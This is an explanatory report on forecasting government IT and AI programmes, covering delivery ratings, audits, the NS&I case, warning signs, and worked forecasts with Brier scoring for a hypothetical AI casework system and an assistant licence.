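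Paying only for working parts also has limits. England's NHS programme largely paid its suppliers on delivery, which protected taxpayers from some of the losses, but Accenture left when its own losses grew, and the hospitals still had no systems. If officials can easily extend a contract, though, spending can grow far beyond the original amount without a new competition. IBM's work on Phoenix began with a C$5.7 million contract, and repeated amendments took the total above C$650 million, according to PIPSC, a union that represents Canadian public employees. The first contract didn't cover the whole job, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the cost overrun.

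### How governments lose their engineers

The US government decided to hire more engineers because of the HealthCare.gov rescue. In 2014 it set up the US Digital Service, which sent small teams to troubled projects, and 18F, a group inside the General Services Administration that built software for other agencies and helped them buy it in smaller pieces.

In January 2025 President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it part of his campaign to cut government spending. The administration dismissed dozens of the service's staff in February, and 21 others resigned together. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F and dismissed its whole team. In December the government announced the US Tech Force, a scheme to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Two years is long enough to repair a website, but most replacements of core systems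 take longer.

Britain still has its central team, the Government Digital Service, but keeps moving it between departments. In July 2024 the government moved it from the Cabinet Office, where it had been since 2011, to the technology department. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that changing priorities and the delays caused by the move had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's digital plans. In 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would abolish the technology department and send the team to the culture department (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, warned that the departments taking over the work may lack the capacity for it.

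Nobody has measured how much these changes harmed particular projects. But a six-year programme will probably span at least one reorganisation, so engineers on the agency's own payroll are a better sign that it will deliver than a promise of help from a central team.

### The same arrangements in an AI programme

| Arrangement | What it would mean for AI | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Few users first | One office uses the tool, and experienced staff check its answers before others join | Rare errors seldom appear in a small group |
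| Replaceable parts | The model is separate from the records and payment rules, so engineers can change it | The agency has to repeat its tests after every change |
| In-house engineers | The agency writes its own test cases and keeps them from the supplier | People with these skills are hard to recruit and keep |
| One senior owner | The same official answers for the launch and for the savings a year or more later | A long term also keeps a poor leader in place |
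| Pay for working parts | The supplier earns its fee when the tool reaches an agreed accuracy on the agency's cases | A supplier facing losses may leave |

Replaceable parts matter more for AI than for older software, because developers withdraw a model version about 16 months after releasing it. An agency that had built one model into every part of its pensions system would have to rework much of that system each time a version was withdrawn.

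Small releases are less reassuring for AI than for a payment system, where a fault usually affects many similar cases and so is likely to show up early. A small trial can easily miss a chatbot's rare but dangerous answers. Even a small release of a system that scores or decides cases can harm people, so the agency should test the system's decisions before acting on any of them.

These arrangements make the most difference to AI in core systems, because licensed assistants already come with several of the same advantages. A forecaster should look for them in the programme's history rather than its plans. HealthCare.gov's contractors used agile development (building and testing software in short cycles), but they lacked the computing capacity to test each piece properly. Forecasters should check when a real user first completed a real task, how many of the agency's own staff can test the supplier's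 work, when the senior owner took the job, and what the agency would owe if it ended the contract now.

If those answers are good, it seems reasonable to cut the odds of a cost ratio above 2 by up to a third, the same reduction as for strong outside review. If both apply, the combined reduction should be at most half, which would lower a 14% chance to about 7.5%. The arrangements don't justify forecasting an earlier completion date, since Universal Credit had most of them after 2013 and still finished years late.

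## Warning signs while a programme runs

A reference class already includes programmes that missed milestones or changed their plans, so a sign of trouble should lower a forecast only if failing programmes show it more often than successful ones. For the same reason, a programme that shows none of the usual signs two years after approval should get a better forecast than it had at the start. Official delivery ratings are the easiest sign to find, but they are often late and too favourable.

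### Red, amber and green

Britain's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) publishes a yearly rating of green, amber or red for each of the government's major projects. Green means successful delivery looks highly likely. Amber means it looks feasible, but the project has significant problems that its managers can probably solve. Red means it appears unachievable, and the project may need a new scope or a decision on whether to continue. Of the 189 projects in March 2026, 29 were green, 109 amber and 34 red, and 17 were exempt (NISTA, 2026). An amber rating is little use to a forecaster because most projects have one.

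The project's senior owner sets the colour rating unless NISTA has supported or reviewed the project in the past six months. HM Treasury's *HMT Government Major Projects Portfolio Data March 2024* (2025) lists the owner's and the reviewers' ratings in separate columns, and where they differ, the reviewers' rating is the safer guide. Ratings can also be months old when published, as the March 2024 ratings were when they came out in January 2025. Since April 2026, NISTA has overseen only about 80 projects and left the rest to departments.

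The American equivalent, the Federal IT Dashboard, dates from 2009. Each agency's chief information officer scores its major IT investments from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk). The website shows 1 and 2 as red, 3 as yellow, and 4 and 5 as green. It colours cost and schedule separately, using green if they vary from the plan by less than 10%, yellow for 10–30% and red for more. In April 2026 the White House budget office said it would replace the Dashboard, but gave no date for the new system.

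### Auditors' checks on the American ratings

GAO has twice assessed the risk of a sample of investments itself and compared its results with the agencies' ratings. It published the first comparison in its *IT Dashboard* of 2016 and the second in its *IT Dashboard* of 7 October 2026.

| | Ratings from April 2015 | Ratings from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investments reassessed | 95 | 53 |
| GAO agreed with the agency | 22 (23%) | 27 (51%) |
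| GAO found more risk | 60 (63%) | 24 (45%) |
| GAO found less risk | 13 (14%) | 2 (4%) |

In the 2026 audit, agencies had not updated 21 of the 53 ratings on time. Bracken (2026) reports in *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says* that GAO made 17 recommendations to nine agencies, but the departments of Commerce and Defense disagreed with theirs.

The ratings may have improved between the audits, since several agencies changed their rules to account for current risks. But the first audit covered only investments with at least 80% of their budget planned for development, so the two samples may not be comparable. Both audits also compare the agencies' judgement with the auditors', and GAO accepts that agencies may have information its auditors lacked.

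The 2016 results suggest that a red rating deserves much more trust than a green one. Nextgov's *Agency CIOs Undercount 'High-Risk' IT Projects, GAO Says* (2016) reports that agencies rated 61 of the 95 investments green (low-risk), while GAO rated only 15 green. Agencies had rated five of those 15 yellow, so GAO confirmed only ten of the 61 green ratings. GAO didn't rate any of the agencies' red investments green.

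### Whether ratings predict outcomes

No published study seems to follow rated projects through to their final cost, date and benefits. NISTA's figures for the 42 projects that left its portfolio in 2025–26 allow a rough check. Twenty-six reported that they had met their objectives, seven closed early and nine left for other reasons. Across all 42, the last ratings were 17 green, 21 amber and three red, and one project was exempt.

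NISTA's totals don't link each project's rating to its outcome, but they do limit how closely the two could have matched. At least three of the seven projects that closed early were rated amber or green, even if the three red projects and the exempt one were all among the seven. At least eight of the 26 reported successes were rated amber or red. Not all of these mismatches are rating errors, because ministers sometimes close a healthy project when their priorities change.

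A programme reported as a success may also have missed its original deadline by years. NISTA counts the final stage of the move to Universal Credit among the 26, although the original deadline for the move was 2017.

NISTA now uses an AI tool to flag projects likely to turn red. This may give officials more time to act, but the tool predicts ratings, so it can't correct for ratings that are too favourable.

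### National Savings and Investments

National Savings and Investments (NS&I) is the British state savings bank that sells Premium Bonds. A single supplier, now called Atos, had run most of its operations since 1999. In 2020 NS&I set out to replace that arrangement with five contracts and modernise its systems by March 2024. The events below come from the National Audit Office's *National Savings & Investments' Business Transformation Programme* (2025).

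| Year | Official rating in March | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Amber | Reviewers warned of serious skills gaps; the plan left no time for testing or delays |
| 2022 | Amber | In August reviewers judged the plan undeliverable; in December NS&I failed to award one of the contracts and got approval to extend Atos's contract by a year |
| 2023 | Red | The rating returned to amber in June, after a first reset; a later review found that six of the seven main risks remained |
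| 2024 | Red | The original end date passed with no live service modernised; NS&I began a second reset in July |
| 2025 | Red | Reviewers warned that gaps in the design and mismatched contracts could cause further delays |

Outsiders couldn't see most of the reviews at the time, and NS&I's public statements were misleadingly positive. After the first amber review, NS&I said there were "no significant concerns regarding feasibility". It later reported "further progress" for 2022–23, the year of the first red rating.

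In 2021 a forecaster had little to go on except the amber rating and the record of legacy replacements, which was already a reason to doubt the March 2024 completion date. The extension of Atos's contract in December 2022, three months before the official rating turned red, was much stronger evidence and made completion by that date very unlikely. The rating returned to amber in June 2023, but it then applied to a revised plan, so it was no reason to raise the forecast for the original date.

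Low spending was another warning. NS&I's 2023 business case forecast spending of £199.6 million on the programme by March 2024, but because of delays it had spent only £111 million. A forecaster who looked only for overspending would have mistaken this shortfall for good news.

In December 2025 NS&I still had no agreed plan and couldn't tell MPs how much it had spent, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *NS&I’s transformation programme* (2026). A draft plan showed the work running past March 2028 and over budget, but NS&I hoped to meet that date by compressing the work and "deprioritising" parts of it. The committee was not confident that NS&I would succeed. On that evidence, the chance of delivering the full original scope by March 2028 seems below 10%.

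### Resets and other changes to the plan

NS&I's programme shows how much changing the baseline can reduce a reported overrun. NS&I's latest estimate of the programme's delivery cost, excluding running costs, is £841 million. The National Audit Office published the earlier estimates but didn't audit them.

| Business case | Estimated delivery cost | Latest estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline, 2020 | £202m | 4.2 |
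| Outline, 2020 | £401m | 2.1 |
| Full, 2023 | £511m | 1.6 |
| Revised full, 2024 | £841m | 1.0 |

The estimate doubled in 2020 alone, before the programme had signed any of its new contracts. Growth this early is a useful sign that officials don't yet understand the work.

Resetting a project's cost and schedule baselines can also hide problems from the people who are supposed to catch them. GAO found in 2013 that the US Social Security Administration reset its projects' baselines every year, which made variances harder to detect. In another case, officials had planned to review a troubled investment but changed its cost and schedule commitments instead. Bracken (2026) reported in *OIG dings GAO over documentation of evolving IT modernization strategy* that GAO's own five-year IT plan became open-ended without clear documentation.

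An honest reset can still improve a programme, as it did with Universal Credit, so the forecaster should add a second question about the new date. Meeting the new plan's first milestones is better evidence of recovery than getting the plan approved.

Moving functions to a later phase makes the launch date easier to meet but delivery of the full scope less likely. Cutting tests may also help a programme launch on time, but it raises the risk that the service will fail once people use it, as happened with Canada's Phoenix pay system. The departure of the senior owner is a weaker warning sign, because few officials stay for the whole of a long programme. It matters more if they leave just before launch or the post stays empty for months.

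When a programme stops reporting benefits, forecasters should first lower their probability that anyone will ever publish a figure. NS&I has put off monitoring its benefits until it has an agreed schedule. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's guidance for independent reviewers, *Assessing Delivery Confidence of Digital Projects* (2024), gives a project only a medium score on benefits if it has identified them but isn't actively managing them.

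### Why bad news arrives late and projects continue

Mark Keil, an American information systems researcher, has spent decades studying why managers learn of trouble so late. In a survey he published with Andrew Snow and Linda Wallace in 2007, software project managers indicated that they biased 60% of their status reports, and that the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. These figures are self-reported, so the true rates could differ.

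A warning can be lost even if each manager only occasionally softens it. If it passes through three managers, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on unchanged, it reaches the top intact only about half the time. Staff are more likely to stay silent if they expect blame or think nobody will act.

Managers may also hear a warning and ignore it, which Keil and Daniel Robey called the "deaf effect". NS&I fits this description better, because outside reviewers had put their concerns in writing. Several of them told the National Audit Office that NS&I acted on their advice slowly or not at all. When MPs asked the chief executive about a "good news" culture, he pointed to higher scores in a staff survey.

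The people overseeing a project can be slow to act on warnings too. The Treasury knew about NS&I's first red rating but began to intervene directly only in 2024, and accepts that it should have done so earlier. American law requires a review of any major IT investment that stays high-risk for four quarters in a row. GAO found that, of eight agencies with such investments, five held no review and three held reviews that didn't meet the legal requirements. The law also provides for denying further development money to an investment that is still high-risk a year after its review, which gives officials a reason to avoid a high-risk rating.

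Continuing to fund a failing project is known as **escalation of commitment**. Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai surveyed IT auditors in 2000 and estimated that it affected 30–40% of projects to some degree. One cause is the *sunk cost effect*, the reluctance to abandon something after spending heavily on it. Another is the *completion effect*, in which people continue because the end seems close.

Continuing can also be the right decision, since stopping doesn't recover money already spent. NS&I calculated in 2024 that finishing the programme would be better value than returning to a single supplier. NS&I was judging its own programme and had a poor forecasting record, but it was right to compare those options. For a forecaster, escalation mainly means that a troubled programme is more likely to continue, late and over budget, than a purely financial calculation would suggest.

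### Signs from AI in daily use

Once officials start to use an AI tool, its usage records are more informative than a colour rating. The best simple measure is the share of intended users who use it each week after the first three months. The forecaster should follow the same group over time, because total use can rise as new offices join even if the first ones stop using the tool. If the share of weekly users in the first office falls from 60% in month one to 25% in month six, the programme will probably fail the test of use without major changes.

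The share of outputs that staff correct is harder to interpret. If it falls from 12% to 4%, the tool may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking. To find out which, experienced officials can recheck a random sample. If they still find errors in about 12% of outputs, the fall is a warning sign that staff are checking less.

Cost per case should include the staff time spent checking and repairing the AI's work. Suppose a case used to cost €8. The AI costs €0.40 a case, an official who costs €30 an hour spends five minutes checking each result, and staff redo 10% of cases the old way. The total is €3.70 a case. If checking takes 12 minutes, the total rises to €7.20, and most of the saving would be lost even if the AI were free.

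An overdue evaluation is a modest warning sign, because officials have more reason to publish good results quickly than bad ones. But a shortage of analysts can also cause delay. Publication alone doesn't indicate success. Britain's trade department, for example, published an evaluation that found no robust evidence of higher productivity.

### How much weight to give each sign

No study has measured how strongly these signs predict failure, so the sizes below are judgements, meant as starting points for updating a forecast numerically.

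| Sign | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| Red official rating | Divide the odds of meeting the current date and budget by three |
| Amber rating, or green from the project's own officials | No change |
| Green rating from outside reviewers | Raise the odds of meeting the current date and budget by up to half |
| Baseline reset | Halve the odds of meeting the new date until the programme meets its first new milestones |
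| Major tests or a pilot cancelled | Halve the odds that the service works properly at launch |
| Functions moved to a later phase | Halve the odds of full scope by the original date, or set them to zero if the new date is later |
| Senior owner leaves | Cut the odds of meeting the date by up to a fifth |
| Benefits reporting stops | Halve the odds that anyone publishes a figure |
| Weekly use of an AI tool below a third of intended users after six months | Divide the odds of passing the test of use by three |
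| Promised evaluation more than six months late | Cut the odds of a measured benefit by a quarter |

A forecaster shouldn't multiply all these changes together, because one problem can produce several signs. For example, NS&I's poor understanding of its own systems contributed to its failed contracts, second reset and red rating. It is safer to make the full change for the strongest sign and only a small further change for the others, unless they clearly have a different cause.

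## A worked forecast for an AI programme

A hypothetical benefits agency employs 20,000 caseworkers, who decide claims using a case system from the 1990s. The agency plans to add an AI model that reads each file and drafts a decision for a caseworker to correct and sign. On 1 January 2027 the finance ministry gives its final approval, with a budget of £400 million and four years to finish. In return, the agency promises to cut the average time spent on a case by 15%.

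Five other invented details affect the forecast:

- The budget includes no contingency. It sets aside £80 million for AI charges during the rollout, which depend on use and have no cap.
- Officials have already assumed that AI will make the programming cheaper.
- The plan leaves time for large-sample tests and for changes of model.
- Outside reviewers can advise the agency but can't withhold money.
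- The agency intends to start with one office, but no caseworker has yet used the tool on a real claim.

### Writing the questions

The forecaster turns the agency's promises into four questions:

1. Will the build and rollout cost at most £600 million, after removing inflation and counting AI charges until the last office starts?
2. By 31 December 2031, will at least 19,000 caseworkers be using the system on real claims?
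3. By 31 December 2033, will a published evaluation with a comparison group find that handling time fell by at least 10%, counting the time spent checking and correcting drafts?
4. Will the system go ten years from its first use without a court or regulator suspending it, or the agency withdrawing it because of wrong decisions?

The first three questions set easier targets than the agency promised, since they allow 50% more money, an extra year and a third less benefit. The agency has already hired the evaluators and agreed to publish whatever they find, so the third question doesn't need a separate forecast of whether the findings will be published.

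The record of past costs leaves out cancelled projects, so all four forecasts apply only if ministers let the programme finish. The separate forecast for cancellation is a 20% chance, near the middle of the published range of 13–29% for software projects.

### Starting figures

The Oxford researchers' record of finished IT projects gives these starting figures for cost.

| Chance of staying within the figure | Multiple of the budget | Cost |
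|---|---|---|
| 50% (P50) | 1.0 | £400m |
| 80% (P80) | 1.5 | £600m |
| 90% (P90) | 2.1 | £840m |
| 95% (P95) | 3.6 | £1.4bn |

The last two rows follow from the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to their 2022 data. The P80 comes from Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a study for Britain's Department for Transport that draws on the same group's database. The department's *TAG* workbook (2021) contains the full curves, which give the other percentiles.

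Most of the projects behind these cost figures were far smaller than this one, and the largest estimate in the 2022 data was $593.5 million. Public projects also have a worse record than IT projects in general. If 14% of public projects cost at least twice their estimates, as McKinsey found, the P90 would be about £1 billion.

To estimate the completion date, the forecaster starts from the typical delay of 24% that Budzier and Flyvbjerg found in public projects, which extends 48 months to about 60. The deadline in the second question is 60 months after approval, so its starting probability is 50%. Oxford Global Projects, however, found a median delay of zero among 1,318 IT projects and 51% among 36 British ones. The British figure would mean about 72 months.

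There is much less evidence on benefits. In the same study, about half of 211 IT projects delivered the cash benefits in their business cases, while a fifth delivered 15% or less of them. The only starting point for estimating the risk of serious harm is the rough range of 1–12% for automated systems in welfare.

### Adjusting for AI and governance

About 18% of IT projects cost more than 1.5 times their estimates, so the starting odds of breaking the £600 million limit are 18 to 82. Uncapped AI charges make this more likely. If they came to 3.5 times the planned £80 million, the total would reach £600 million even if everything else came in on budget, and an AI agent can use five to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot answering a simple question. The forecaster therefore makes a judgement to double the odds to 36 to 82, which gives a 31% chance of breaking the limit.

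Doubling the odds of exceeding each cost on the curve raises the median cost to roughly £450 million, the P80 to £780 million, the P90 to £1.4 billion and the P95 to £2.4 billion.

Governance does not change the forecast yet, because the reviewers can only advise and the small first release is still a plan. If the reviewers could withhold money and had stopped projects before, the forecaster could cut the odds of breaking the limit by a third, which would raise the chance of staying within it to 77%. The size of that cut is also a judgement. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' figures on modular projects would imply a cut of about 60% for a programme split into small parts, but those projects were things like solar farms, so a third is safer for a claims system.

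The date forecast stays at 50%. It would fall to 40% if the plan left out the testing.

The forecaster adjusts the benefit forecast twice, using judgement each time. The programme has to achieve only two thirds of the promised saving, so the forecaster first raises the odds by half, which takes the probability from 50% to 60%. The forecaster then halves the odds, which lowers the probability to 43%, because agencies that measure benefits probably manage projects better than most and because time spent checking drafts will reduce the saving. An experiment described earlier suggests that the target is within reach, since public sector staff finished a document task 34% faster with generative AI. If drafting takes 40% of the time spent on a case, the same gain would save about 14% of that time before any checking.

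The forecaster uses 15% as the probability of harm, slightly above the starting range, because caseworkers under pressure to save time may sign drafts without reading them properly. The evidence doesn't support a figure this exact, but the next calculation needs a single number.

| Test | Starting probability | After judged changes, to the nearest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at most £600m | 82% | 70% |
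| In use by the end of 2031 | 50% | 50% |
| At least 10% less handling time | 50% | 45% |
| No suspension or withdrawal | 88–99% | 85% |

### Checking against the Treasury's range

Britain's Treasury publishes percentages that officials add to their estimates to correct for optimism bias. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (June 2026) tells officials to use their own organisation's record first and, if they have none, the generic values in guidance dated April 2013.

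HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* puts software in a category called equipment and development, for which it adds 10–200% to capital cost and 10–54% to duration. For the invented programme, this gives a cost of £440 million to £1.2 billion and a duration of 53 to 74 months.

The upper figure is the average error, not the worst case, found in past projects at the outline business case, a stage before final approval. Officials start with that percentage and reduce it as they deal with the causes of overruns. Someone independent should verify the evidence before they reduce it. To bring 200% down to 50%, and the cost to £600 million, the agency would have to show that it had dealt with three quarters of those causes, which it could hardly do before any caseworker had used the tool.

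The forecast's median cost and its duration of 60 months both fall within the Treasury's ranges, and its P90 cost of £1.4 billion is above the top of the cost range. This is only weak support for the forecast, because a cost range of £440 million to £1.2 billion would fit almost any forecast and the underlying study dates from 2002.

### The chance of passing all four tests

If the four tests were independent, the chance of passing them all would be 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.85, or about 13%. Even if they aren't independent, the chance can't be higher than 45%, which is the chance of passing the hardest test, saving enough time. It would reach 45% only if every programme that saved enough time also passed the other three tests.

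The true figure probably lies between these because one problem can make a programme fail several tests. If the old case system is hard to connect to, the agency will spend more, finish later and give its staff a worse tool. Cost and time overruns are linked in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's data, where the typical project that went more than 25% over budget finished 41% late, compared with 24% for projects with normal costs.

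But the link is far from perfect, and passing one test can make another harder to pass. An agency can meet its deadline by skipping checks, which makes harm more likely, or cut costs by dropping the functions that would have saved the most time.

One way to estimate the chance of passing all four tests is to take them in order and estimate the chance of passing each, given that the programme has passed the earlier ones. Suppose a programme that finishes on time has an 85% chance of meeting the cost limit. The chance for a late one must then be 55% to keep the average at 70%. Suppose also that a programme on time and within the limit has a 60% chance of saving enough time, and that one that passes all three tests has a 90% chance of avoiding serious harm. With a 50% chance of finishing on time, the chance of passing all four is 0.50 × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.90, or 23%. Including the 20% chance of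 cancellation reduces this to 18%.

The uncertainty about harm has little effect on the combined figure, though it matters far more to the claimants. If we treat the tests as independent, lowering the risk of harm from 15% to 2% raises the combined figure only from 13% to 15%, and increasing the risk to 40% lowers the figure to 9%.

### A budget and a reserve

The finance ministry could give the programme £450 million, its forecast median cost, and hold another £150 million in reserve. The total would have a 70% chance of covering the cost. For an 80% chance, the reserve would have to be £330 million.

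A cap on the AI charges would be much cheaper than setting aside more money. It would remove the reason for doubling the odds, so the P80 would fall from £780 million to £600 million. The ministry should therefore ask the agency to negotiate a cap first.

The programme's managers shouldn't control the reserve. The lawyer Michael Bywell warned in SCL's *Reference Class Forecasting and Realistic Tech Contracts* (2017) that when forecasters raise a budget, people may spend all of it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's guide to appraising projects, also advises that contingency funds should typically be held outside the project.

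The guide also warns that a P90 often fails to capture rare, extreme costs. This programme has a 5% chance of costing more than £2.4 billion. No ministry would hold a reserve large enough to cover that, so the programme needs a rule for when to stop instead.

### A stopping rule

A sensible rule is to stop when finishing would cost more than the remaining benefits are worth. To apply it, the ministry has to put a value on the time saved. Suppose each of the 20,000 caseworkers costs £40,000 a year and spends all their time on cases, and the system costs £20 million a year to run. The caseworkers then cost £800 million a year, so a 15% saving is worth £120 million a year, or £100 million after running costs. Over ten years, at the Treasury's discount rate of 3.5%, that is worth about £830 million today. The staff time saved becomes cash only if the agency cuts posts.

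The same arithmetic gives the *switching value*, the smallest saving in handling time that would make the programme worth its cost. It is 8.5% if the programme costs £400 million and 11.5% if it costs £600 million. So the programme could narrowly pass both the cost and the benefit tests and still cost more than it is worth.

The calculation leaves out money already spent, as HM Treasury tells officials to do. Suppose that by the end of 2028 the agency has spent £250 million and needs another £450 million. If early results point to a 12% saving, the benefits are worth about £630 million and the agency should continue, even though the total cost will be £700 million. If they point to a 5% saving, the benefits are worth about £170 million and the agency should stop.

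The rule is worth most if the ministry can apply it early. Suppose the programme will cost £500 million, with a 45% chance of a 15% saving and a 55% chance of a 5% saving. Committing all the money at once loses £33 million on average. If the ministry first spends £60 million of it on one office and continues only if the saving there is 15%, it gains about £115 million on average. This is the most the rule could add, because it assumes that the saving in one office always correctly predicts the saving across the programme.

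### Updating after a reset

In July 2028, 18 months after approval, the agency resets its baseline. The new plan costs £480 million and finishes in June 2031. A reset this early is evidence about how well officials understand the work, so it is a reason to revise the forecast even though the new cost and finish date are within the limits in the forecaster's questions.

Bayes' rule shows how far to move the forecast. It multiplies the old odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how common the new evidence is among successes divided by how common it is among failures. Suppose 20% of programmes that meet such a deadline reset in their first 18 months, and 40% of those that miss it do. These shares are judgements, because nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, so the odds of meeting the deadline fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and the probability falls from 50% to 33%. With a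 ratio of 0.25 the probability would be 20%, and with a ratio of 0.8 it would be 44%.

If the agency had reached July 2028 without a reset, the forecast should have risen to 57%. By the same assumptions, 80% of successes and 60% of failures get that far without a reset, which gives a ratio of 1.33. The two possible updated forecasts average to the original 50% when weighted by the 30% chance of a reset and the 70% chance of none (0.3 × 33% + 0.7 × 57%). A forecaster who lowers the probability after bad news but doesn't raise it when there is none will end up too pessimistic.

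If the ratio of one half also applies to cost, the chance of staying within £600 million falls from 70% to 54%. The chance of passing all four tests then falls from between 13% and 45% to between 7% and 33%. A red rating given a month later for the same reasons as the reset would justify little further change to these estimates.

### Scoring the forecast

By the end of 2033 the forecaster knows the answers to three of the questions. The programme cost £640 million, it reached the 19,000th caseworker in April 2032, and the evaluation found an 11% saving. The question about harm remains unanswered for several more years.

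The **Brier score** is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The table compares the original forecast with that of a minister who gave every event a 95% probability.

| Test | Result | Forecaster | Score | Minister | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Failed | 70% | 0.49 | 95% | 0.90 |
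| Date | Failed | 50% | 0.25 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Benefit | Passed | 45% | 0.30 | 95% | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 0.35 | | 0.60 |

The forecaster scored much better than the minister, but worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to every question. Three related answers from one programme are far too few to judge anyone. Average scores over several dozen programmes start to show who forecasts well.

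Scores can also show whether an adjustment helps. Without the doubling for AI charges, the cost forecast would have been 82% and its score 0.67 instead of 0.49. If the doubling also improves scores in other programmes, forecasters should keep it. They should score updates separately from original forecasts, because updates draw on later evidence. The revised date forecast of 33% scored 0.11, but the forecaster had 18 more months of evidence when making it.

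### A £5 million licence

A second invented agency buys a general-purpose AI assistant for 10,000 office staff. It pays a fixed £5 million for one year, or £500 a person. Nobody has to connect the tool to an old system.

| Test | Probability (judged) |
|---|---|
| Costs at most £5.5m | 95% |
| Available to everyone within three months | 90% |
| Saves at least ten minutes a day per licence, measured with a comparison group | 40% |
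| No suspension, or withdrawal because of wrong answers | 98% |

The chance of passing all four tests is 34% if they are independent and at most 40% in any case. The range is narrow because nearly all the doubt is about one test, whereas in the £400 million programme three of the tests were seriously in doubt. The forecaster should therefore spend most of their effort examining how staff use the tool and how the evaluators will measure the time saved.

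Buying a standard product doesn't always make costs predictable. In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's data, about a quarter of standard software projects went more than 25% over budget, compared with 18% of projects that built their own. But the standard projects probably involved fitting the software to an organisation, whereas this agency is only switching on a service at a fixed price. The Treasury's range for outsourced services, 0–41% on running costs, would put the bill at £7 million at most, but a reserve of £500,000 is plenty because the price is fixed.

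The licence also has a low switching value. If an hour of staff time costs £30, the assistant pays for itself when it saves each person about four and a half minutes per working day, or nine minutes per user if only half of them use it. The agency could therefore fail the ten-minute test and still have made a reasonable purchase. As a stopping rule, if fewer than a third of the staff use the assistant each week after six months, the agency should plan not to renew the licence, or to renew it only for those who do.
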